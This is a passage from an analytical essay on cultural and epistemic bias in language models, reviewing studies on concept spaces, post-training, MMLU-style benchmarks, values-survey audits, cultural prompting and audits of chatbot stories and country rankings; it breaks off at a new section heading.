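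On the other reading, the model maps the input into concepts that belong to no language, works on those, and then maps the result into the language of the answer. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes causal evidence for this from concept patching, in which researchers copy the internal state for a concept from a run in one language into a run in another and check whether the output changes to match. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied a model that processes audio. Although the recordings and prompts were entirely in English, 52.6 per cent of the leading internal words were English and 38.5 per cent were Chinese. "Music" appeared in five languages at once.

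The disagreement may come partly from the methods used. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) applied three methods to the same internal states and got three different mixtures of languages. The logit lens can only output words, so it assigns a word from some language even to a state that belongs to none. The reasoning that models write out before answering is easier to inspect. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) switched this reasoning from English to other languages by starting it with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking".

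Neither reading settles the critics' question. Rodney wrote in English, so the language can express his theory. A shared concept space may still have no place for *okra*. *When Meanings Meet* takes its concepts from human translations, so it includes only concepts that have a counterpart in the other language. Testing terms that translate badly, such as *onipa*, would be more informative, because it would show whether the model keeps the sense of earned standing or reduces the word to "human being".

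### Is the default irreversible?

The most sweeping claim about training comes from two legal scholars, Abiri and Towfigh, in an essay of August 2026. By "epistemic subordination" they mean that generative AI builds the majority's way of knowing into the infrastructure of knowledge, so that every other way counts as a deviation. Their argument has three stages:

1. Models learn mostly from the internet, and the dominant languages and assumptions there become the model's default.
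2. Training makes the default irreversible, because it compresses the data into billions of parameters that nobody can unpack or trace to a source.
3. Alignment (their word for post-training and the controls added later) adjusts what the model says without altering what it knows.

They conclude that the law has to govern how companies build models, because rules about outputs come too late.

The first stage is broadly right about the data. The second conflates two claims, that nobody can trace a default and that nobody can change it. Tracing is hard but sometimes possible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. They could do so because the data were public. Tracing an assumption spread over millions of web pages would be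 much harder, and outsiders cannot attempt it with a closed model.

A default can be changed without tracing its origin, most simply by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety without retraining. It works less well as a remedy for subordination, because at best it restores the proportions in the data. Rodney returns to one in ten, and only for users who know to ask. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that variety for its own sake can also go wrong, because a target such as 70/30 requires particular proportions. As an example of a clumsy correction, Abiri and Towfigh cite Google's Gemini, which was instructed to produce diverse images and drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. They blame the model's baseline, though an instruction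 that ignored the subject of the picture would explain the result equally well.

Further training has stronger effects. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas between opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. This happened in both directions on all six value scales, even when the model had started out leaning the other way, so a short course of training can reverse a default.

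Continued training on ordinary text is another route. Varshney describes UlizaLlama, which the organisation Jacaranda Health made by training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million more tokens of Kiswahili and then on instructions about health, farming and other local topics. Varshney doesn't report whether the model's assumptions changed along with its language. More text also doesn't undo every effect of training. Jang and colleagues found that a model trained on trillions of extra tokens, but not on instructions, sampled about as well as its base model and was still not a reliable sampler.

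Abiri and Towfigh recommend several technical remedies, including post-training data for Indian languages and synthetic data that represents particular cultures. If these work, the default can be changed after all, partly during alignment, which they say does not alter the model's knowledge.

The third stage has better support. Tam found that the partisan structure in Llama 3.1 survived post-training and that researchers could still use it to steer the model. GPT-4o, which answered A every time, could also describe the 70/30 split correctly when asked. On American survey questions, its descriptions of public opinion were less than half as far from the real results as its answers when it played individual respondents.

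But this evidence weakens the second stage. Minority views survive alignment along with the majority's, so a model that leaves Rodney out by default may still contain detailed knowledge of his work. The problem is then which answer the model gives first, and developers can change that more easily than they can rebuild a model.

Dierking and colleagues' results also show that the distinction between what a model says and what it knows is too simple. As training went on, their models lost the ability to follow the opposing view, even when explicitly instructed to, and mostly could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. A small amount of training on recognition raised both abilities from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions. The knowledge had evidently become inaccessible rather than disappeared, but a chatbot user cannot retrain the model to recover it. The experiment used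 deliberately one-sided training, so commercial models may lose much less.

Lawmakers therefore have a narrower place to intervene than Abiri and Towfigh suggest. A regulator who wanted to know why a chatbot omits a school of thought could begin with the example answers, the raters' instructions and the written principles, which are far smaller than the web and which companies already have on file. Inspecting those files would not help where knowledge never reached the training data, as with that of the Neeruganti elders.

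## Tests and guidelines as the measure of knowledge

Developers rely largely on benchmark scores to judge whether changing a quality filter or adding a batch of example answers helped. Abiri and Towfigh object that AI measures minority ways of knowing against a baseline that the people who hold them had no part in setting. This is literally true of benchmarks, because each one has an answer key that somebody wrote.

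### How an answer key works

The best-known benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 English exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options. The model picks one, a program compares it with the answer key, and the score is the percentage of matches. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent, so a model that scores 40 per cent may have answered only a fifth of the questions without guessing. A harder successor, *MMLU-Pro* (2024), has ten options per question, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 10 per cent.

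MMLU scores are also used outside AI research. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* describes MMLU as a frequent headline indicator of general knowledge and uses it to compare countries. On MMLU, 140 more correct answers add one percentage point, whether they concern chemistry or American law. A new version of a model that had learned a great deal about Akan inheritance would score almost the same as before, and if it also got 140 more questions on American law wrong, its score would be about a point lower.

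Some answer keys are correct only in the place where they were written. For example, the hypothetical test question "At what age can a citizen first vote in a national election?" has different correct answers in different countries.

| Option | Correct in |
|---|---|
| A. 16 | Austria |
| B. 17 | Indonesia |
| C. 18 | United States |
| D. 21 | Singapore |

An American examiner would mark C as correct and might see no need to name the country in the question. If a translator then put the question into German, the answer key would still list C, and a model that correctly told a user in Vienna "16" would lose the mark. Developers who trained the model to score higher on this test would be training it to give Austrians the American answer.

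MMLU has a whole subject of this kind, Moral Scenarios, whose instructions refer to moral standards in the US. A Yoruba translation of it still tests knowledge of what Americans think is wrong, although the US standard is at least explicit in the instructions, unlike in the voting question.

### How much of MMLU is Western

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how common such questions are. They drew 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people read each one. The readers tagged questions that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English to answer correctly. The researchers counted a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers applied the same tag.

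In the sample, 792 questions, or 28 per cent, were culturally sensitive. Of those that needed regional knowledge, 64.5 per cent concerned North America and 20.4 per cent Europe. Of those that needed cultural knowledge, 86.5 per cent concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States, and 1.1 per cent, or about four questions, concerned African culture. The culturally sensitive share was 68 per cent in the humanities, about 3 per cent in science and mathematics, and zero in clinical knowledge.

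The 28 per cent probably understates the share of culturally sensitive questions in the full test. The sample gave every subject equal weight, but MMLU has roughly 900 questions on Moral Scenarios and only about 100 in many other subjects. All the sampled Moral Scenarios questions were culturally sensitive. Even so, most MMLU questions have the same answer in Accra and Boston, and a Ghanaian student may well want a model that can answer questions about American history. The problem is using those questions to judge how good a model is in Twi.

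Singh and colleagues then translated the test into 41 languages and ranked 14 models in each. People checked or wrote part of the translations. The study compared each model's rank on the whole sample with its rank on each of the two parts. On the questions that did not depend on culture, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by 3.7 places in total. On the culturally sensitive questions, 5.7 models changed rank, by 7.3 places in total.

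They read this as a sign that cultural content distorts rankings, but some of the difference comes from the make-up of the sample. Questions that do not depend on culture make up 72 per cent of it, so a ranking based on them was likely to resemble the overall one. The culturally sensitive questions also come mainly from the humanities, and some models may simply be better at humanities than at science. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) later compared 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages in *Gold vs. Translation* and found that the two sets of questions in translated MMLU produced almost identical rankings. Their models ranged from very small to very large, which makes similar rankings more likely. The content of MMLU is clearly lopsided, but the evidence that this changes the rankings is weaker.

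### Is there still a language gap?

Translated tests are good at showing whether a model performs worse in one language than another, because the questions are the same. MMLU-ProX, a translation of MMLU-Pro, has 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Abiri and Towfigh cite it as evidence of a large gap, but report two sets of results. In their text, the best models score about 70 per cent in English and 40 per cent in languages such as Swahili. In their footnote, the scores are 80.7 per cent in English, 57.0 in Yoruba and 58.6 in Wolof. The two sets probably come from an earlier and a later version of the study, in which case the gap had already narrowed.

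Neither should now be taken as current. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, which uses a shorter version of Singh and colleagues' test, gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an average of 93.2 per cent over 16 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The firm's language breakdown, *Benchmark multilingüe de modelos de IA*, puts the model at 95 in English. Even if it scored 95 in every other language, a score below about 60 in one would pull the average under 93. Its scores in Swahili and Yoruba are probably much higher than that. These questions are easier than those in MMLU-ProX, so a gap may remain on harder material, but the leading models no longer score as low as 40 per cent in Swahili.

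Closing this gap would say nothing about local knowledge, because translation leaves the subject matter of the questions alone.

### What local exams can show

Tests that start from local material avoid this limit. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 questions from school, professional and licensing exams in 52 countries. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), covers 91 languages, 32 of them African, and sorts more than 220,000 questions by how their answers depend on place. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the best commercial and best open-weight models tested, with the questions in their original languages.

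| Kind of question | Example | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 81.1 | 70.9 |
| Answer varies by country | A speed limit | 77.7 | 66.5 |
| Well-documented fact about a place | A major war | 86.4 | 80.0 |
| Local knowledge with little written about it elsewhere | A folk practice | 75.2 | 57.0 |

All the models did worse on the last kind of question than on well-documented facts, as the critics would predict. The commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on average. They also did 4 to 10 points better on questions about particular places in the original language than in English translation, so some of their information about a place may be easier to retrieve in its own language. But GPT-5.5 translated the questions without a full human check, and it may have garbled local terms that the questions depended on.

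The models' weak spots are concentrated in certain countries. Romanou and colleagues found that 23 models together did no better than chance, in either language, on 13.6 per cent of questions about particular places. The share was 34.2 per cent for Ghana and 30.0 per cent for Nigeria. They think the most plausible explanation is that the models lack the knowledge. That fits about half of the Ghanaian cases, where the models seem to have guessed. In the other half, the models scored well below chance, which guessing does not explain. They must have tended to pick the same option marked as wrong, either because they share a mistaken default or because the answer key is wrong.

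Some answer keys may be faulty, or some questions badly extracted. The best model scored only 31.7 per cent in Galician, a language of Spain so close to Portuguese that a strong model should read it easily. Romanou and colleagues also warn against comparing languages or countries, because their exams differ in subject and difficulty.

Two features of the design limit what can be learned from the scores about epistemic colonisation. First, the instructions specify which country a question comes from. A model can therefore answer questions about speed limits and voting ages correctly but still default to American rules when a user doesn't mention a country, and the critics object to this default. Second, GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, was used to classify which questions counted as local knowledge. Two human experts broadly agreed with its classifications on a sample of 100 questions,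 but they worked from the English translations.

Local exams are also written by people in authority. The new collection has more questions in Persian than in any other language, 24,102, all from Iran. Another 12,005 questions come from mainland China. Some questions concern disputed events or political and religious positions. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a single right answer for a whole region "can present a single authority's view as fact". A developer who used these exams to improve a model might replace an American standard with an education ministry's. The Neeruganti elders of Bengaluru set no exams, so neither standard would include their knowledge.

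### Whether translation is good enough

Local exams are expensive to collect, and *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) notes that most languages have no reliable tests except machine-translated ones. So it matters how well a translated test can replace a local one.

Thellmann and colleagues made seven comparisons between translated MMLU and local tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two tests order each pair of models. Tau is 1 if the tests agree on every pair and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often. The 29 models form 406 pairs. For Swedish university entrance and professional exams, tau was 0.89, so the tests disagreed on about 22 pairs. For questions about Swedish people and events, it was 0.51, or about 100 disagreements.

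Large models tend to do well on every test, so Thellmann and colleagues also checked whether scores on translated tests helped predict scores on local ones after controlling for model size and reading comprehension in the language. The translated scores clearly helped in four pairings, with weaker evidence in two. They did not significantly improve predictions for the test of Swedish facts, but this was also the only test without multiple-choice options, which may explain part of the result.

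Ranking models in the same order as a local test is a limited success. If every model got nearly all the questions about Sweden wrong, but the larger ones did slightly better, translated MMLU might rank them perfectly without showing that none of them knew much about Sweden. A company choosing a supplier may need only the ranking, but someone asking whether local knowledge has survived in the models needs the local score.

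Researchers have also compared test scores with users' preferences, with mixed results. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Scores on a test written in China correlated with Chinese users' judgements at 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that scores on INCLUDE, which consists mostly of local exams, had a slight to moderate negative correlation with ratings on the same site, by then called LMArena. Local origin evidently does not guarantee that a test's scores match users' preferences. They should not have to match, since people can prefer a fluent answer that gets the local law wrong.

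### Ethics guidelines as a second standard

AI ethics guidelines set in advance what counts as harm, roughly as an answer key sets what counts as knowledge. In "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines", a 2019 review of 84 documents, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found that most came from richer countries, above all in North America and Europe. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The documents broadly shared five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but differed on what each required.

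Participation in writing AI guidelines has since widened. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with no African member, published influential principles in 2019. But in 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific body, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics whose drafting group included experts from every region. The Global South has therefore had some part in writing the rules, though critics can still argue that it joined late and was amending a list whose main headings were already in place.

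They object to the content because it treats the individual as the unit of privacy and harm. In a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, Sabelo Mhlambi contrasted the Western idea of a person as a separate rational being with *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that people become persons through other people. In *ubuntu*, a system can do harm by damaging relationships, even if it respects each individual's rights. Work sympathetic to the critics can also focus on the individual. Ma and Valton count decolonising AI as part of their subject, but when they discuss wrongful beliefs, the people wronged are the individuals the beliefs are about, even though a program forms those beliefs by generalising about a group.

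A standard based on individual consent can fail to protect a group, as a case from genetics shows. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The donors had signed broadly worded consent forms, but no donor could consent on behalf of the tribe, and the results concerned members who had never given blood. Text and recordings in an AI training set raise the same problem.

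Defenders of common principles can answer that Western law also recognises group rights. Abiri and Towfigh themselves point to Canada's constitutional commitment to its multicultural heritage and the European Union's duty to respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. African law also includes individual rights. Ghana's 2012 data protection act protects individuals, and the African Charter of 1981 covers the rights of both individuals and peoples. Táíwò would ask whether Ghanaians chose the 2012 act or had it imposed on them. Individual rights can also protect people, such as the widows in Spivak's essay, from their own communities.

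The critics have found a gap, but the African Charter suggests that drafters can fill it by adding group rights to a common standard instead of abandoning the standard. Deciding who may consent for a group is harder. The Havasupai have an elected tribal council, which sued over the samples and got them back in a settlement, but Twi speakers have no comparable body.

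## What models say about the world outside the West

The exam questions in INCLUDE-2.0 come with the name of a country and an answer key. Chatbot users often ask open questions without saying where they live, so researchers have also audited models' answers to such questions.

Critics tend to run together four different faults in the answers. The Akan rules on inheritance, under which a man's land traditionally passed to relatives on his mother's side, can illustrate all of them:

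- **Ignorance:** the model has never learned the rule.
- **Stereotype:** the model applies the rule to everyone in Ghana, including peoples who trace descent through the father.
- **Western default:** the model knows the rule, but it answers a general question about inheritance as if land always went to a spouse and children.
- **Failure to reason within another framework:** the model can state the rule, but when a user asks it to settle a dispute by Akan custom, it awards the land to the sons anyway.

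Fixing one fault in a model's answers can bring out another. For example, naming a country in the prompt might stop the model from defaulting to a Western perspective but lead it to stereotype that country.

### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Most audits of values use the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to people in many countries for about four decades. The audits measure cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those that people in a given society give. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used ten of the survey's questions in roughly the following way (the numbers here are made up):

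1. They asked a model what share of a population would choose each answer. On national pride, from 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud), the model might say 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, which gives an average of 1.75.
2. They put the model's average and the country's survey average on a common scale by dividing by the standard deviation of people's answers. If the country's average is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.75, the model is off by 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40.
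3. They combined the questions into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, authority and the family. The other runs from "survival" to "self-expression", or from a concern with security to a concern with tolerance, equality and taking part in public life.
4. They treated the two scores as a position on a map. A model that is off by 0.3 on one score and 0.4 on the other is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 units from the country.

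Earlier studies mostly asked for the model's own answer. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Mohammad Atari and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question 1,000 times for their 2023 preprint "Which Humans?" and compared its answers with surveys from 65 nations. The answers were outliers by world standards and came closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five gave answers that resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

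Daryani and colleagues made the most current of these comparisons, testing four recent models against 40 countries. They first asked about "a population of adults" and then named the country. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and each country's latest survey position.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 71% |
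| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% |

The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. A model that placed its "population of adults" exactly at the centre would have done better than any of these four, so current models' default is still well off-centre. These figures alone don't show that the default is Western, because they measure distance and not direction.

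Even when the models were given the country, three of the four placed countries too far towards self-expression. The Chinese model, Qwen, did so most, by 0.118 units, which is small on a map where countries range about 0.70 either side of the middle. This hints at a Western lean, and if there is one, it doesn't depend on having a Western developer.

Four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A shortage of data would not predict this, since Japanese has more web pages per speaker than English. The models placed Iran most accurately, with an error of 0.09 units. The sample includes only two countries in sub-Saharan Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, so it provides little evidence about the region that critics mention most.

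### Wording, option order and noise

A model's answer to a survey question can change for reasons that have nothing to do with values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data (0.114). A researcher who listed the options in the opposite order could therefore have concluded that the model resembled a different country.

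Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' study with 12 models, mostly small or older ones, and measured the noise in each answer:

noise ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on their map, about the distance between some countries. Their map uses a larger scale than Daryani and colleagues' map.

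This seriously weakens claims that one model is more Swedish than another, but it weakens the claim that models share a lean much less, because the ratio divides by the differences between *models*. Suppose every model rates the justifiability of homosexuality at 9 or 10 out of 10, and the average in some country is 3. The models differ so little that a small amount of noise can push the ratio above 1, even though they are all far from that country's average. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half, and the friendly and combative tones moved them further in that direction on average. That half also contains some countries outside the West, such as Uruguay, so "Western" is a more specific label than the finding supports.

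The other two models refused too many questions to have a position. Llama 3.1 refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, which was built for Arabic, refused questions about national pride. Refusals like these leave no answers to the questions on which countries differ most.

Daryani and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking for a whole distribution instead of a single answer and averaging ten repetitions. They also cite evidence that such distributions hardly change when the wording does. Their finding of an off-centre default is therefore more robust than the coordinates in the earlier studies.

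### What a national average leaves out

If half of a country's people rate abortion at 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it at 10, the average is 5.5, which is nobody's opinion. A model that answered 5.5 would still score perfectly when compared with that average. National averages also hide the views of minorities and of dissenters within the majority, who are often the people critics want models to represent.

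A bigger problem for the argument about knowledge is that the survey covers opinions on topics that social scientists chose. None of its questions could be answered with the Akan concepts *okra* or *sunsum*. How closely a model matches Ghana's averages therefore doesn't show how well it can explain Akan philosophy. Survey studies are decent evidence of whose opinions a model gives by default, but almost no evidence of whose concepts it uses.

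Models are also slow to reflect changes in a society's averages, and a picture that is right on average but hardly changes is a mild form of stereotype. When Daryani and colleagues named a country without a year, the models' answers fitted a survey that was on average between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7.0 years (Claude) older than the latest one. For ten countries that had moved in a clear direction since about 2000, the models typically reproduced 45 to 68 per cent of the change. Six countries had turned back towards their earlier values at some point, and the models reproduced these reversals in four of 24 cases.

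### What naming a country changes

Tao and colleagues suggested a simple correction called cultural prompting, in which the user tells the model to answer as someone from a particular country. With the more recent models they tested, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. For the rest, it made no difference or moved the answers further from the survey results.

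The phrasing of the prompt makes a large difference. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages and for 13 combinations of language and country. The gap between a model's answer and the distribution of survey answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, started at between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt narrowed the gap, with Egypt as an example. A minus sign means the gap widened.

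| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question in Arabic, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if you are from Egypt | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| How would someone from Egypt answer? | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Writing in another language barely helped, and it made three of the models' results slightly worse. Mentioning one's own country, probably the most an ordinary user would do, helped only a little. The models did best when the question explicitly asked what other people think. (Gemini's best figure covers only the 79 per cent of questions it answered.) This suggests that the models have more information about other countries than they use when answering people from those countries, and that their answers reflect a default more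 than a lack of information.

Even the best of these improvements removed only about a fifth of the gap, compared with 61 to 71 per cent in Daryani and colleagues' study. The scoring partly explains the difference. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a whole population, which made much of the remaining gap unavoidable. If people in a country split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, for example, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.40.

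The uneven gains suggest that the models hold a stereotype of each country that is right about its best-known features and unreliable on the rest. The gains were largest on religion and, for some models, gender roles or work, and smallest on democracy and trust in institutions. Jordan, Egypt, India and China gained a lot, while Britain, Canada and the United States gained little, as one would expect if the models' answers were already close to those of these three countries. GPT-5.4 correctly portrayed Arab countries as more religious than the world average. But it portrayed Indians as trusting institutions much more than they report, missed the high level of trust in China, and overstated Argentinians' and Colombians' optimism about science.

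*The Culture Within* (2026) compares open-weight models' answers with documented social norms in 75 countries. When the models answered freely, they matched the norms of five English-speaking countries more often than those of the other 70, by 21.8 points for Llama, 26.3 for Gemma and 23.6 for Qwen. When they chose from a list, the gaps were 7.9, −1.4 and 11.2 points. The models could often recognise the right behaviour but did not suggest it themselves. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing one, so weak knowledge may explain some of the difference. Even so, this is among the clearest evidence that not knowing other countries' norms and defaulting to those of English-speaking countries are separate faults. The study concludes that users elsewhere have to supply context that English-speaking users can leave out, and are more exposed if that context is wrong.

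### Reasoning within another framework

A model can match a country's answers without working through a problem by that country's rules. *The Culture Within* comes closest to testing whether models can use those rules. Giving a model a sentence about the value behind a norm brought its answers 6.6 to 11.1 points closer to the norm, even when the sentence and the norm shared no significant words, so the models must have inferred some of the behaviour from the value. The gain was largest for values such as tradition and dominance, which differ most from the models' usual advice.

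Khan and colleagues found a worse match when they asked models to answer as people from particular countries. The average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. Computer-optimised prompts reduced this to 1.94 times. On those figures, a Brazilian survey would have been a better guide to Nigerian opinion than a model answering as a Nigerian. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but matching 180 separate answers is also harder than matching two averages, so it is unclear how much models have really improved since then.

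A more direct test would be to give a model a rule and ask what follows from it. Under Akan descent, for example, a dead man's sister's daughter's son belongs to the family that holds the land, while his brother's son does not. Current models would probably get this right, because applying a stated rule takes only ordinary logic. A harder test, and one more relevant to the critics, would be to ask for advice on a real family quarrel and check whether the model kept to the rule when it conflicted with what a Western lawyer would call fair. Surveys cannot show this, because each question is independent of the others.

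### Twelve names and four questions about development

McKenna and Tshuma used open questions instead of a survey. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Of these, 96 asked for a story, from two openings, twelve names and four chatbots. In one opening the character "got out of bed". In the other, the character collects a matric certificate (South Africa's school-leaving qualification) and can't wait to tell the family. The names suggested different races and genders:

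- Black South African or Zimbabwean: Nompilo Tshuma, Mthokozisi Sithole, Melukuthula, Nomfundo Moyo and Thando Magadla
- Afrikaner men: Schalk, Jacobus and Hennie van Wyk
- South African Indian: Trevino Naidoo
- English-sounding or ambiguous: Sioux McKenna, Jo-Anne Mitchell and Jean

In McKenna and Tshuma's reading of stories written by ChatGPT, characters with Black African names lived in townships or on the edge of cities, were short of money, and hoped to repay their families' sacrifices. Afrikaner men had bursaries and timetables. The stories focused on women's feelings and relationships and on men's plans. Fathers were nearly always stoic, and in stories about young Black men they were often dead or missing. ChatGPT placed a character named Sioux McKenna in a flat overlooking Central Park in New York. When McKenna repeated the prompt from her own account, the character became a researcher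 in Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea.

The stories include township details and a sentence in isiZulu, so the problem is closer to stereotype than ignorance, though some of the evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks. McKenna and Tshuma seem to compare examples from two different story openings. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi has just straightened his bed, while its Schalk is celebrating with his family and planning to thank his teachers. Schalk's scene belongs to the story about the certificate, and someone who has just finished school is likely to have plans whatever his name is. The comparison of Grok's Nompilo with its Schalk has the same problem, and those characters also differ in gender as well as race. McKenna and Tshuma report that the patterns held across all the outputs, and they may well be right. But a firm result would require generating each story many times, comparing only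 stories with the same opening, and using readers who did not know the characters' names.

The other 16 prompts covered four questions: the one about the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds, how African countries can achieve development, what developing countries need, and how aid organisations should work in Africa. Besides Rodney, Amin and Fanon, McKenna and Tshuma looked for Julius Nyerere's programme of African socialism, *ujamaa*, the political scientist Claude Ake's critique of the lending conditions imposed in the 1980s, and African feminists such as Sylvia Tamale, but found none of them. On aid, every chatbot recommended local ownership and accountability to the people receiving it, but none examined whether aid creates the dependency it is supposed to relieve. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo argued in *Dead Aid* that it does. One of the 16 answers, from Claude, mentioned her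 book as a sign that people disagree about aid.

These omissions are stronger evidence than the stories, because anyone can check whether a name appears. They show what the models leave out by default. McKenna and Tshuma make the stronger claim that the models can represent *ubuntu* only as something exotic. Their prompts can't establish that, because none of them asked for a story or an answer from an *ubuntu* point of view. Mollema's Akan questions have the same limit.

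McKenna and Tshuma call their findings only suggestive and say that their positions as two South African academics, one white and one Black, affect how they read the stories. They used free versions of the chatbots, apart from the logged-in session. A paid model might have mentioned Rodney, and newer ones may do so now. This weakens any claim about the best models' abilities, but it matters less for the worry about students, since many of them use free versions.

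### Twenty million comparisons of places

For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. A typical query was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", with an instruction to pick one and give only its name. They used 311 such comparisons, on topics from bread and art to intelligence and smell, for countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods.

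With 197 countries and territories, asking about every pair in both orders takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries for each comparison. A country gained a point if the model chose it in both orders, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and otherwise kept the same score. Scores could run from −196 to 196. Asking in both orders addresses one of the objections to surveys, since a preference for whichever country came first would cancel out.

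All the high-income countries, along with China and India, ranked near the top for having "smarter" people. Every African country except Tunisia and South Africa ranked in the middle or lower, and Chad was last. France ranked first for art and bread. Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low for bread, despite having baked goods such as *kisra*, a Sudanese flatbread.

Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings by five overlapping biases:

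- Availability: some places have far more text about them that is easy to collect.
- Pattern: the model repeats words that often appear together, such as a country's name and "smart".
- Averaging: it smooths out differences within a place.
- Trope: it recycles familiar images, such as tall, blond Swedes.
- Proxy: it substitutes something measurable, such as Michelin stars, for a quality that is hard to measure.

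These explanations are plausible, but Kerche and colleagues inferred them from the rankings and could not inspect the training data. The University of Oxford's headline, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), also goes beyond the results. To show that a model *amplifies* a prejudice, researchers would have to compare its answers with the text it was trained on, or with what people already think.

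The main weakness of Kerche and colleagues' method is the instruction to pick one. Khan and colleagues examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o valued the lives of some nationalities above others. They also found a ranking of countries when they gave the model four options, none of them neutral. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. Kerche and colleagues' method can likewise make a very slight preference look decisive, since a model that favours Germany by 51 to 49 may name Germany whichever country is listed first, just as it would at 99 to 1. Even with the instruction, about 16 per cent of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals, most often on insulting subjects such as stupidity and ugliness. When asked in the ordinary chat window for the best country in the world, ChatGPT gave a long answer with several criteria, although the countries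 it named were all rich and mostly Western.

The rankings are therefore good evidence that the model associates wealth with merit, but poor evidence of what users read in its answers. The association doesn't depend entirely on forced choice. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) used ratings of places and also found that poorer areas scored lower on subjective questions. GPT-4o-mini is now an old, small model, and the same rankings may not hold for current ones. Kerche and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of choices differed between it and the larger GPT-4o, but they compared the two on a single question, about which places are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people.

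### Asking the people who hold the knowledge

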